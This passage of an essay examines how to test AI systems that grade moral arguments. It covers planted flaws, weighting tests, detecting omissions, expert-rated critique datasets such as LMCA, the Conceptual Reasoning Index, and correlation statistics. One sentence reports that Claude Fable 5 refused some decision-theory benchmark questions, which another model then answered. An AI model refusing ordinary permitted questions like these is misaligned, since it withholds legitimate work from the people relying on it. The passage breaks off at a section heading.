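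Two students named much the same facts: the new material is cheaper, nobody has tested it properly, and the customer doesn't know. Both would refuse to sign the document approving the material. As the engineer, one would refuse to use it even if the company fired her, while the other was uncomfortable but would leave the decision to management. The first treated the patients' safety as decisive, and the second let the manager's authority outweigh it. A grader who only ticked off considerations, or looked only at whether the students would sign, would have little reason to mark them differently.

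Pinkus and colleagues attribute much of the difference to professional knowledge. The student who refused knew that a hip implant depends on long-term reliability and that even good ones fail. So people sometimes weigh a consideration badly because they lack factual knowledge, and a tester can plant that kind of mistake as an uncontroversial flaw. If version E had said that the daughter's interest is slight because nobody can find out whether she inherited the disease, a grader could reply that a genetic test exists. But version E gives no such reason, and two people who know everything about the disease could still disagree about how much the father's embarrassment matters.

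### Tests of weighing that all sides can accept

Some weightings are so bad that nobody would defend them. Suppose a doctor learns that her patient is poisoning his wife, and someone argues that she shouldn't warn the wife because the patient's embarrassment would outweigh his wife's life. Utilitarians and Kantians will reject that comparison. So will absolutists about confidentiality, who agree that the doctor must stay silent but for a reason that has nothing to do with embarrassment. A tester can confirm that a panel of people with opposed moral views all reject misweightings like this one, then plant them and count how many a grader reports.

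A grader might object to this example only because of its conclusion. To check, the tester can write pairs of arguments with the same facts and considerations but rank the considerations in opposite orders. In one pair, the father is likely to kill himself if the doctor tells his daughter now, and he has agreed to tell her himself next week. One argument is that the risk to his life outweighs her interest in knowing a week sooner, so the doctor should wait. The other is that her interest outweighs the risk, so the doctor should tell her now. The panel should prefer the argument for waiting.

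The better argument should favour silence in half of the pairs and disclosure in the other half. A grader that simply prefers disclosure will then get half of the pairs right, which is no better than guessing. With 20 pairs, a guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. The tester should also have the grader mark each argument separately, since a side-by-side comparison would show which sentence has changed. The proof checker with its database would fail this test because it would give both arguments in every pair the same mark.

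Another kind of pair keeps the ranking and changes what is at stake. The tester could write two copies of version E, one in which the disclosure would embarrass the father and one in which it would probably drive him to suicide, and keep in both the claim that this outweighs the daughter's interest. The claim is more believable in the second copy, and people can see that without knowing exactly how much embarrassment matters. The tester can count how often the grader gives the more believable copy a higher mark.

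Kagan's objection is a reason for caution about what such a pair can show. A grader that responds correctly when the daughter's pregnancy raises the stakes might respond the same way when she is adopted and the pregnancy makes no difference. So the tester should repeat each change in several settings, including some where it shouldn't matter. The panel should also check every pair, because a change that normally strengthens an argument may weaken it in an unusual case, as in Dancy's examples.

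These tests work only where people with opposed moral views agree on the direction. A grader could pass all of them and still be a poor judge of closer cases, such as one that weighs a father who would be seriously depressed for months against a daughter who isn't planning to have children. The panel will probably split on that case, leaving the tester no basis for marking either ranking wrong. The tester can still record which way the grader leans. If the grader prefers the argument for confidentiality in 17 of 20 contested pairs, a hospital should know that before using it to mark trainees' essays.

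## Recognising moral insight and noticing what is missing

Versions A and F of the argument about the doctor differ only in F's remark that genetic information may belong to the family as well as the patient. Neither version contains an error, but only F raises the question of whose secret this is.

A strict grader could mark F down for concluding that the doctor may not tell the daughter while leaving its own question open. But a grader that sees no difference between A and F has overlooked the most interesting remark in any of the six versions.

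### What philosophers mean by moral understanding

Philosophers call a closely related ability moral understanding. Alison Hills gives the best-known account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), where she asks what is wrong with taking moral beliefs on trust. A trainee might ask a wise colleague whether to tell the daughter, hear "no", and believe it. If the colleague is reliable, the trainee may well know that telling the daughter would be wrong, but she couldn't say why and would have to ask again about the next patient.

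According to Hills, the trainee lacks a set of abilities, which Routley (2024) lists in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why, follow other people's explanations, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do all this in relevantly similar cases.

Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, finds Hills's account too narrow. She thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much in gaining it. A woman who grew up with a parent's Huntington's disease may grasp what is at stake for the daughter long before being able to explain it. Sliwa may be right about people, but a tester sees only what a grader writes, so the abilities on Hills's list are the ones to test.

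Understanding an idea takes less than insight, since anyone can understand a commonplace one. But a grader only needs to understand F's remark well enough to see that it matters, not to come up with it.

### Why an error count can't reward insight

A has no errors, so nothing F adds can give it a better error count than A's. Adding a new idea can even raise the count, because it gives the author another chance to make a mistake. If F also said that each child has a 25 per cent chance of developing the disease, when the true figure is 50, an error count would rank it below A, even though an editor could correct the number in seconds and A would still lack the idea.

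An argument can also be flawless but banal. For example, "Doctors should respect their patients, and she is this man's doctor, so she should respect him" is valid and its premises are hard to deny, but nobody would learn anything from it.

A book can be worth reading even if one of its arguments fails, and John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* is a famous example. Mill argued that the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring. Mill has his defenders, but even philosophers who side with Moore still read the book for its other ideas. A grader that flagged the passage would be doing its job, but we would learn almost nothing from the flag about whether the book is good.

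A tester can remove an insight from an argument more easily than plant one. The tester then knows exactly what is missing and can check whether a grader identifies it. Deletions are also likely to be hard to detect, since the seven planted errors missed by every system Litvak tried were all omissions.

### How well models notice that something is missing

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested about the simplest version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of changes to computer code, then showed 14 models both the original and the shortened text and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program would get a perfect score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, had an average F1 of 71.2 per cent, and no model scored above 40 per cent on the code changes.

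Fu and colleagues also gave three of the models a reversed test, inserting lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines. All three scored about 99.5 per cent on the poems and at least 86 per cent on the code. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate the parts of a text to one another, can't attend to text that is absent. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7 per cent on average, which fits this explanation. But a grader can't be given placeholders, because whoever inserted them would need to know where the gaps were.

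These models are out of date, and a grader rarely has the full text to compare with. A newer test, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to real grading. The researchers studied AI judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation and check the clinical note that another AI system wrote from it. The researchers made flawed copies of notes that matched their transcripts, then tested eight judge designs on 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

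When the copy contained an addition or alteration, the judges preferred the correct note 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When the copy was missing a fact, they preferred the correct note only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. When shown one note at a time, as in ordinary use, none of the eight designs could usefully tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Changing the wording or polling the same judge eight times didn't help.

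Splitting the job into two steps helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. The table gives the results for single notes, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-separating of the eight designs in pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| List and check, in several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
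| List and check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The one-prompt version catches more of the incomplete notes, though both list-and-check methods miss most of them. Measured by d′, the two methods are equally good at telling the notes apart, and the one-prompt version catches more because it has a lower threshold for flagging a note.

The eight designs all ran on one model with its reasoning switched off, which saves money, but one would want reasoning on when grading ethics. Two of them also ran on a Gemini-family model whose reasoning can't be switched off. It did better on single notes but was still much worse at catching omissions than additions. Fox works for a company that sells AI evaluation, though these results don't make AI evaluation look good. People may not have the same trouble with omissions. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages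 to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

A moral grader can't simply copy the list-and-check method. A transcript contains the facts that ought to be in the note, but a description of the doctor's case can include every fact about the father's illness and still omit the idea that the information might belong to the family, so the grader has to supply that idea itself.

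### Finding what matters among irrelevant detail

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out what matters in a situation without being told. They divide moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall conclusion, and saying what further information would help.

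Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections, including one about whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. Six models and members of the public answered questions on all five abilities, and the researchers chose the best human answer for each vignette. Then 590 other members of the public compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each ability. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any ability, and every model did better on at least one.

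Vignettes like these make moral issues easier to spot because they leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and use morally loaded words, such as "steal". For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished stories with loaded language removed and irrelevant details mixed in. In one, which never uses the word "neglect", Ethan visits a home to see whether it is fit for a rescue cat. It is a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what else he saw, but she tells him to keep it to himself.

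The table lists every model whose answers differed significantly from the human ones. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise contests into a score for each contestant. A score of zero means the model's answers were rated as good as the human ones. A score of 0.33 means raters would prefer the model's answer about 58 per cent of the time, and −0.35 means about 41 per cent.

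| Ability | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek V3 0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 0.20 | None |
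| Asking for further information | DeepSeek V3 0.22, Llama 3.3 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than the public at identifying relevant features in one experiment and worse in the next. The irrelevant details may be the reason, but a lot else changed. The models may have seen the published vignettes in training, the human answers came from a new group, and most of the raters were now British instead of North American.

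The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and the 586 raters judged them no better than the public's on any of the five abilities. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage in everyday cases, or perhaps lay raters can't recognise it. The raters didn't agree strongly on which answer was better. On average, 73 per cent sided with the majority, compared with about 64 per cent if eight people chose at random.

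A follow-up found more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 1,000 cases with and without distractions, such as an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat. Using the same cases both times removes most of the doubts about the earlier comparison. The models often listed a different number of morally relevant features when distracted, but the lists meant much the same. On a scale where identical texts score 1, lists for the same case had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

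The earlier result still stands, because the new cases were easier in one respect. The researchers selected them with a dictionary that scores words for moral content and favoured the clearest examples, whereas the stories in the earlier experiment had their loaded words removed. The researchers also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. An average can also hide the loss of one good idea. If nine of ten features match at 0.87 and the tenth scores 0.61, no better than an unrelated case would, the average is still 0.84.

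### Deleting the insight from version F

A deletion test on version F is easy to set up, because F without its extra remark is version A. The grader marks both without knowing that they are related, and the tester checks whether A gets a lower mark than F. The imaginary grader that caught every planted error in B and C fails this test, because it gave A and F the same mark.

A could get a lower mark because F is longer and graders may favour length. The tester therefore needs a third copy that replaces the remark with a commonplace one, for example that medical information is sensitive and doctors should think carefully before they pass it on. The marks in this table are invented averages out of ten.

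| Copy | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F, with the remark about the family | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| F, with a commonplace instead | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| A, with neither | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Both graders score A lower than F by 0.8 points. But Grader 1 scores the commonplace almost as high as the real point, so it seems to reward length or a thoughtful tone, while Grader 2 responds to the point itself. The tester would need to repeat this with many arguments before saying much about either grader.

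In a harder version, the grader sees only A and has to say what important consideration is missing. This is closer to insight, because the grader must think of the consideration itself. The results on clinical notes are a reason to expect lower scores on this version, although a model that lists considerations before it reads the argument might do fairly well.

Either way, someone must first agree that the deleted point mattered. A reader who thinks a secret belongs to whoever confided it, whatever it is about, will regard F's remark as a mistake and prefer A. Researchers have the same trouble with details that are supposed to be irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used hand-checked distractors and still calls moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual".

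Even in medicine, it is hard to get graders to agree on how much an omission matters. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models how much each missing detail mattered, the models agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair of models, given written rules for grading severity, reached 0.66. Medical rules can be based on the harm a gap might do to the patient, but rules for moral arguments would have to specify which considerations matter, and people often disagree about exactly that. The tester could keep only the deletions that a panel with opposed moral views agrees weaken the argument, but this would probably exclude the most original points.

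A fixed rubric has a related weakness. If its writers never thought of family ownership in the doctor's case, F gets no credit for mentioning it, and a score adjusted for length might put F below A. Zhu and Lazar found some considerations only in model-written rubrics, which suggests that human experts leave out a good deal.

Rubrics written by models also have gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write complete answer keys for questions with known answers, such as which words in a list contain a double letter. The models were much better at judging one candidate answer at a time than at writing the whole key, and they mostly erred by leaving answers out. When they reviewed a key, they caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Letting a model reason before writing a key closed the gap when a simple rule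 defined the right answers, but no such rule defines the relevant considerations in a moral case.

One remedy is to add an open criterion, such as "makes an important point that is not on this list". F could then get credit for its remark. But deciding whether a point is important requires the judgment that the rubric was meant to replace, so experts would have to check at least a sample of the grader's decisions.

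### Seeming insightful

Asking readers which argument is more insightful is easier, but it measures how insightful the arguments seem to them. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

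The word "perceived" in that title is important because lay ratings measure how advice strikes the public. They are good evidence of that, which matters to anyone worried about how much people will trust the advice. But they are weak evidence that the advice addressed what mattered in a case, because fluent prose and a sympathetic tone can make a commonplace seem thoughtful. Ratings also depend on the reader's background. The idea that genetic information belongs to a family may strike a layperson as profound, while a medical lawyer has heard it many times.

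The optimistic study of distracted models inherits some of this weakness. It relies on earlier work, including the study by Dillion and colleagues, to show that models do well on undistracted cases, and doesn't check whether the models' lists for those cases are any good.

A tester can help keep style from making answers seem more insightful than they are by having one writer put them all into the same style, as Kilov and colleagues suggest for future work. Raters could also name the point that impressed them, so that experts can judge whether it matters.

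A grader may still praise F because it has read similar praise elsewhere. This is likely enough, since the judge in the real case recognised the family's competing interests in the information. Hills, quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, distinguishes a person who is "her own moral compass" from one who merely has access to a compass. She requires that understanding carry over to similar cases, which suggests a way to test which kind a grader is. The tester could add F's remark to an argument about a patient who has broken his hip in a fall and doesn't want his daughter to know. A grader that understood the remark in version F should object to it here, because the daughter can't learn anything about her own genes from his broken hip.

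## Whether error-catching and judgment of arguments go together in practice

Testing how well a grader judges premises, weights and insight takes a lot of expert time. A seeded-flaw test needs much less of it. If graders that catch errors were usually good at these judgments too, a tester could use the detection rate instead of testing the judgments separately. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the two go together for moral arguments. But philosophers have long debated a similar question about people, whether skill in argument makes someone a moral expert, and a few recent datasets come close to what a tester would need.

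### Skill in argument as a sign of moral expertise

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer made a well-known case for a link between catching errors and judging arguments. He was replying to the view, held by C. D. Broad among others, that moral philosophers know no more than anyone else about right and wrong. Singer thought they had an advantage because their training should make them unusually good at arguing and at detecting invalid inferences, they understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and they can think about moral questions full-time.

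A seeded-flaw test measures skill in detecting invalid inferences. This skill might improve someone's moral judgment, because people who notice bad inferences should notice some of their own and so hold fewer moral beliefs that rest on a mistake. A trainee who accepts an absolute rule of confidentiality only because she confused "if" with "only if" will drop it when she sees the confusion. But the skill doesn't help with a belief that doesn't rest on a bad inference. Someone who starts from a cruel premise will reach more cruel conclusions by reasoning well than by reasoning badly. Singer didn't claim that skill in argument was enough, and he offered no data on how much it helps.

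Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) gives another argument for a link between catching errors and judging arguments. Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree, and one of his answers is to look at their track records. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has a reason to trust the astronomer about things the novice can't check.

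A detection rate looks like this kind of record, because someone who knows no ethics can check whether a grader noticed the "if" in version B, and might then trust its opinion of the premises. The astronomer's record is good evidence because the astronomer uses the same knowledge of orbits to predict eclipses and to make many other claims. A grader's record is good evidence about premises only if catching errors and judging premises draw on the same ability, and the record can't show that they do.

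### Why a moral judge's record is hard to check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath stresses that ethics has no independent check like waiting to see whether a predicted eclipse happens. If two advisers disagree about whether the doctor may tell the daughter, we can only compare their answers with our own moral judgment, or with that of a third person whose reliability is just as open to question. So nobody can rank people by how often they have been right about contested moral questions and then check whether the highest-ranked also catch the most errors.

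Michael Cholbi describes a related difficulty in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). Moral experts don't need moral advice from others, and the people who do need it don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, so they can't tell who the experts are. A hospital that wants a grader for its trainees' essays seems to be in the same position. Its staff can check the grader only if they can tell good moral arguments from bad ones, in which case they can mark the essays themselves.

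The difficulty is less severe for a grader than for a moral adviser, because an expert can check a sample of the grader's marks. A hospital may have an ethicist who can mark 30 essays but not 3,000, and she can compare her marks on those 30 with the grader's. Her own marks may be unreliable, however. Probably the best check on them is to have several experts, preferably with different moral views, mark the same arguments separately and see whether they agree.

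### Experts who rate critiques

The dataset of critiques by Cooper and colleagues, which they now call LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is the closest thing to such a test. Each item is a text that defends a position, together with a critique of it. Experts score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, three of which matter most here:

- **Correctness:** the proportion of the critique that is correct.
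- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.

Multiplying strength by centrality gives how much of the position the critique refutes, so a product of 0.25 means the critique refutes a quarter of the position. Cooper and colleagues rely on the product because raters often split the credit between strength and centrality differently. The remaining dimensions are clarity, irrelevant content, focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

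Because the raters score correctness separately, their ratings can show that a critique without errors may still not be very good. One position is that people should use approval voting, where they vote for every candidate they approve of, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique is that voters still have to decide strategically how many candidates to approve of. Four raters scored this critique between 0.96 and 1.00 for correctness but between 0.27 and 0.35 for overall quality, largely because it challenges only one of approval voting's several advantages. A grader that only checked for false statements would have given it close to full marks.

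Conversely, under the rubric, a critique that makes a decisive point and then adds a false claim scores lower on correctness but usually keeps its strength score. The two scores are linked only when a critique gets everything wrong, in which case its strength must be zero.

LMCA's correctness score covers more than uncontroversial flaws. When a critique includes the claim that an answer is intuitive, raters score that claim partly by their own intuitions and partly by what they think most people would find intuitive. So even this score depends on some of the judgment that a seeded-flaw test leaves out.

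### How far the experts agreed

To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They worked separately at first, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. They had instructions to change a rating only for a reason about the critique itself, not because they were outvoted. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings with this formula, in which each term is the size of the gap on that dimension:

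distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × irrelevant content + 0.05 × single issue

For critiques that the human rater found very unclear, only the ratings for clarity and overall quality were used. The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the average of the experts' final ratings.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
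|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025 | 0.169 |

The experts were closer to the average than GPT-5 was, even before they discussed their ratings. This comparison slightly overstates their lead, because each expert's own ratings are part of the average. Discussion helped, but so did double-checking. Emery Cooper, the main rater, double-checked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, which cut her distance from the average from 0.123 to 0.077, although she also had model ratings to check against.

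The agreement among LMCA's raters is encouraging for anyone who thinks careful reasoners tend to agree on which arguments are good. The raters even largely agreed on the strength of one critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. Their agreement was much stronger than the moderate agreement on premises that Wachsmuth and colleagues found, though LMCA's raters had a far more detailed rubric and much more time.

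Large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was correct, and they usually resolved these easily. Disagreements about strength were harder to resolve. When two mid-scale strength ratings differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference.

Three large disagreements survived the discussion. One was about what a text meant, and each side continued to find the other's reading implausible.

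Another case involved a critique that appeals to intuition against the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's at birth, it would be odd to call only one of them free to walk. Raters scored its strength from 0.30 to 0.83 and its correctness from 0.34 to 0.95.

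The last critique concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its correctness scores ranged only from 0.75 to 0.87, but its strength scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. The raters mostly agreed on how much of the critique was true, but they disagreed about whether a supporter of relocation would already have taken this right into account, and so about how much the critique weakened the case for the proposal.

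Cooper and colleagues had a similar difficulty elsewhere in the dataset, with a text arguing that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique of this argument relies on person-affecting views, which hold, roughly, that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. The deaf child isn't worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to such views. The raters had to decide how much to score the critique on how convincing it first seems and how much to take the known objections into account. They tried to balance the two, but didn't always agree on how.

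LMCA has other limits as a guide to moral arguments. Ethics is only one of its topics, alongside decision theory, AI safety, politics and the philosophy of mind. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, so the ratings mostly reflect one person's judgment. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a grader could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique.

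### Whether models that reason longer judge better

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether "thinking" helps models rate critiques. A thinking model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and developers train this ability largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. If practice on checkable problems also improved judgment of arguments, the thinking versions should have done clearly better.

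Error-catching and judgment of arguments didn't go together in Cooper and colleagues' test. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a model lost points if it ranked them in the opposite order from Cooper, and lost more the further apart her ratings were. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Of ten models tested with and without thinking, six did better with it, three did worse and one scored the same. The largest change was 0.015, which is less than the margin of error on either score. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to questions like these.

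This is only weak evidence against a strong link. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the versions without thinking wrote out some reasoning. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports a small, more recent check in which Claude Opus 4.8's loss fell from 0.065 to 0.050 when it reasoned in writing before rating.

Some of what LMCA measures is itself error-catching. One argument in it claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

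1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0.05 or lower overall, since the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The experts gave 0.95 or higher to a better critique, which points to premise 2. That premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

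Rating these critiques correctly requires careful logic but no view about whom Bertie should marry. Items like this one could therefore account for a correlation between LMCA scores and detection rates. A tester would have to exclude such items to find out whether graders who are better at catching errors are also better at moral judgment.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team has since combined LMCA with a test of consistency and a test of decision theory in a larger measure, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). By then LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of them.

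| Part | What the model does | Share of the index | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques of arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers decision-theory questions that have a correct answer | 20% | 100 or very close |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The score can reach only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy.

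On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the overall index, with 73.6 points against a ceiling of about 91. Claude Fable 5, with Opus 5 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, got 98 per cent of the DTBench questions right. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings.

A difference in average scores doesn't show that answering questions with a known solution and judging arguments are separate abilities. A class could average 98 per cent in spelling and 60 per cent in essay writing even if the best spellers also wrote the best essays. DTBench may just be the easier test. To see whether the abilities go together, we need to know whether the models that do better on one part also do better on the others.

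We can learn more about the problem from DTBench's design than from the 98 per cent figure. Its questions concern situations such as Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Decision theorists disagree about whether to take one box or both. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The index counts only the 407. Two models could answer all of those correctly and still give opposite advice about the boxes. Similarly, two graders with the same detection rate could disagree about whether a doctor may ever break a patient's confidence.

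ACCoRD is closer to a check for contradictions. For example, one copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim, and another copy estimates the probability that both that claim and a further one are true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. Of nearly 14,000 such constraints, the index uses 567 that people have checked. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that we can't, by default, trust the model's reasoning about them. Consistency is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, because a model that answered "50 per cent" to both questions would pass this check without having thought about either claim.

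### What happened when researchers trained a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how training on expert ratings affected the judgment of Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size. The model rated LMCA critiques with a single digit. In one group of critiques held back from training, 58 written by models and 42 written by people were nearly worthless, with expert ratings of 0.1 or lower. Before this training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of these model-written critiques, but to only 10 per cent of the human-written ones.

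The 29 per cent represents only 17 critiques, so the Wilson interval runs from about 19 to 42 per cent. It probably also overstates the problem, because some of the model-written critiques in LMCA were selected because other AI judges overrated them or disagreed about them. Still, a grader that gives top marks to fluent nonsense would be a poor judge of moral arguments.

After training, the model gave none of the worthless critiques such a high score. Its ranking improved on all five ways of splitting the data, closing about half the gap to Opus 4.8. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise certain phrases. In a longer run on one split, training on only 262 rated critiques cut its loss from 0.111 to 0.053.

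So a small amount of training can change how well a model judges arguments. If the model's ability to catch logical errors stayed much the same, one ability can change without the other. But the researchers didn't test how well the model caught logical errors before and after the training, so we don't know whether that ability changed too.

### Measuring each ability in more than one way

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether two abilities are separate. They advised measuring each ability by at least two methods. Scores for the same ability should agree across methods, and they should agree more closely than scores for different abilities measured by the same method.

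A tester could measure how well each moral grader catches errors and how well it judges premises, both by having it mark single arguments and by having it choose the better of two. Experts would supply the answers for the premise test, and the arguments in that test should have no uncontroversial flaws, so that catching errors doesn't raise the score. The correlations below are invented.

| Scores compared across graders | Correlation |
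|---|---|
| Errors by marks, errors by pairs | 0.75 |
| Premises by marks, premises by pairs | 0.60 |
| Errors by marks, premises by marks | 0.70 |
| Errors by pairs, premises by pairs | 0.45 |
| Errors by marks, premises by pairs | 0.30 |
| Errors by pairs, premises by marks | 0.35 |

Marks for premises correlate more strongly with marks for errors (0.70) than with the other measure of premises (0.60), so much of the 0.70 must come from the marking. Perhaps some graders use the marking scale more sensibly than others, whatever they are marking. When both the ability and the method differ, the correlations average only 0.325, so a tester who used only marks would overestimate the link.

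That figure is a little too low, because random noise in the scores weakens any correlation. The usual correction divides the figure by the square root of the product of the two same-ability correlations, here √(0.75 × 0.60), which gives about 0.48. In this example the two abilities are linked, but much more loosely than the marks suggested.

### General ability and too narrow a range

Even a correlation that holds across methods may only reflect general ability. Larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, and Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that their ranking of judges mostly followed the models' general reputation. General ability may also explain people's scores. In *Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students’ Argument Critique Skills*, Song, Chao and Attali (2020) had 472 American middle-school students critique a letter full of reasoning errors.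 Among the 282 students whose results they could compare with a state test, scores on the critique tasks correlated at 0.54 to 0.73 with reading and writing scores. A high critique score may therefore reflect reading and writing ability rather than a specific skill at spotting flaws.

Statisticians can estimate how much of a link remains among graders of equal general ability. Write E for catching errors, J for judging arguments and G for a general ability score, and r for the correlation between any two of them. Then:

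remaining link = (r(E,J) − r(E,G) × r(J,G)) ÷ √((1 − r(E,G)²) × (1 − r(J,G)²))

Suppose the rate at which graders detect planted errors (E) has a correlation of 0.60 with how well they judge arguments (J) and 0.80 with their general benchmark score (G), and that J and G have a correlation of 0.70. With G held constant, the correlation between E and J is 0.04 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.09. The detection rate would still help to predict which graders judge arguments well, but the general benchmark score would predict it slightly better, and adding the detection rate to that score would improve the prediction by almost nothing.

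The tester also needs enough graders. With 30, an observed correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.79. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same company share much of their training, so they aren't independent cases.

If every grader in a sample passes the error-catching test, the sample can't show whether graders who catch more errors also judge arguments better. It is easy to end up with such a sample. *LogiConBench* presents a newer benchmark of logical consistency, partly on the grounds that leading models already score above 95 per cent on the existing ones. On a test with 50 planted flaws, the difference between 96 and 100 per cent is two flaws, which could easily be luck. Suppose catching errors and judging arguments have a correlation of 0.60 across a wide range of graders. If a tester uses only graders whose detection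 rates have a third of the standard deviation, the usual formula for restricted range predicts a correlation of about 0.24, even though the relationship between the two abilities is the same.

Adding very weak models would widen the range of scores but also make general ability look more important, since those models do badly on most tasks. It is better to plant harder flaws and choose graders that score similarly on general benchmarks but differ in how many flaws they catch.

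### Why the link may not survive training

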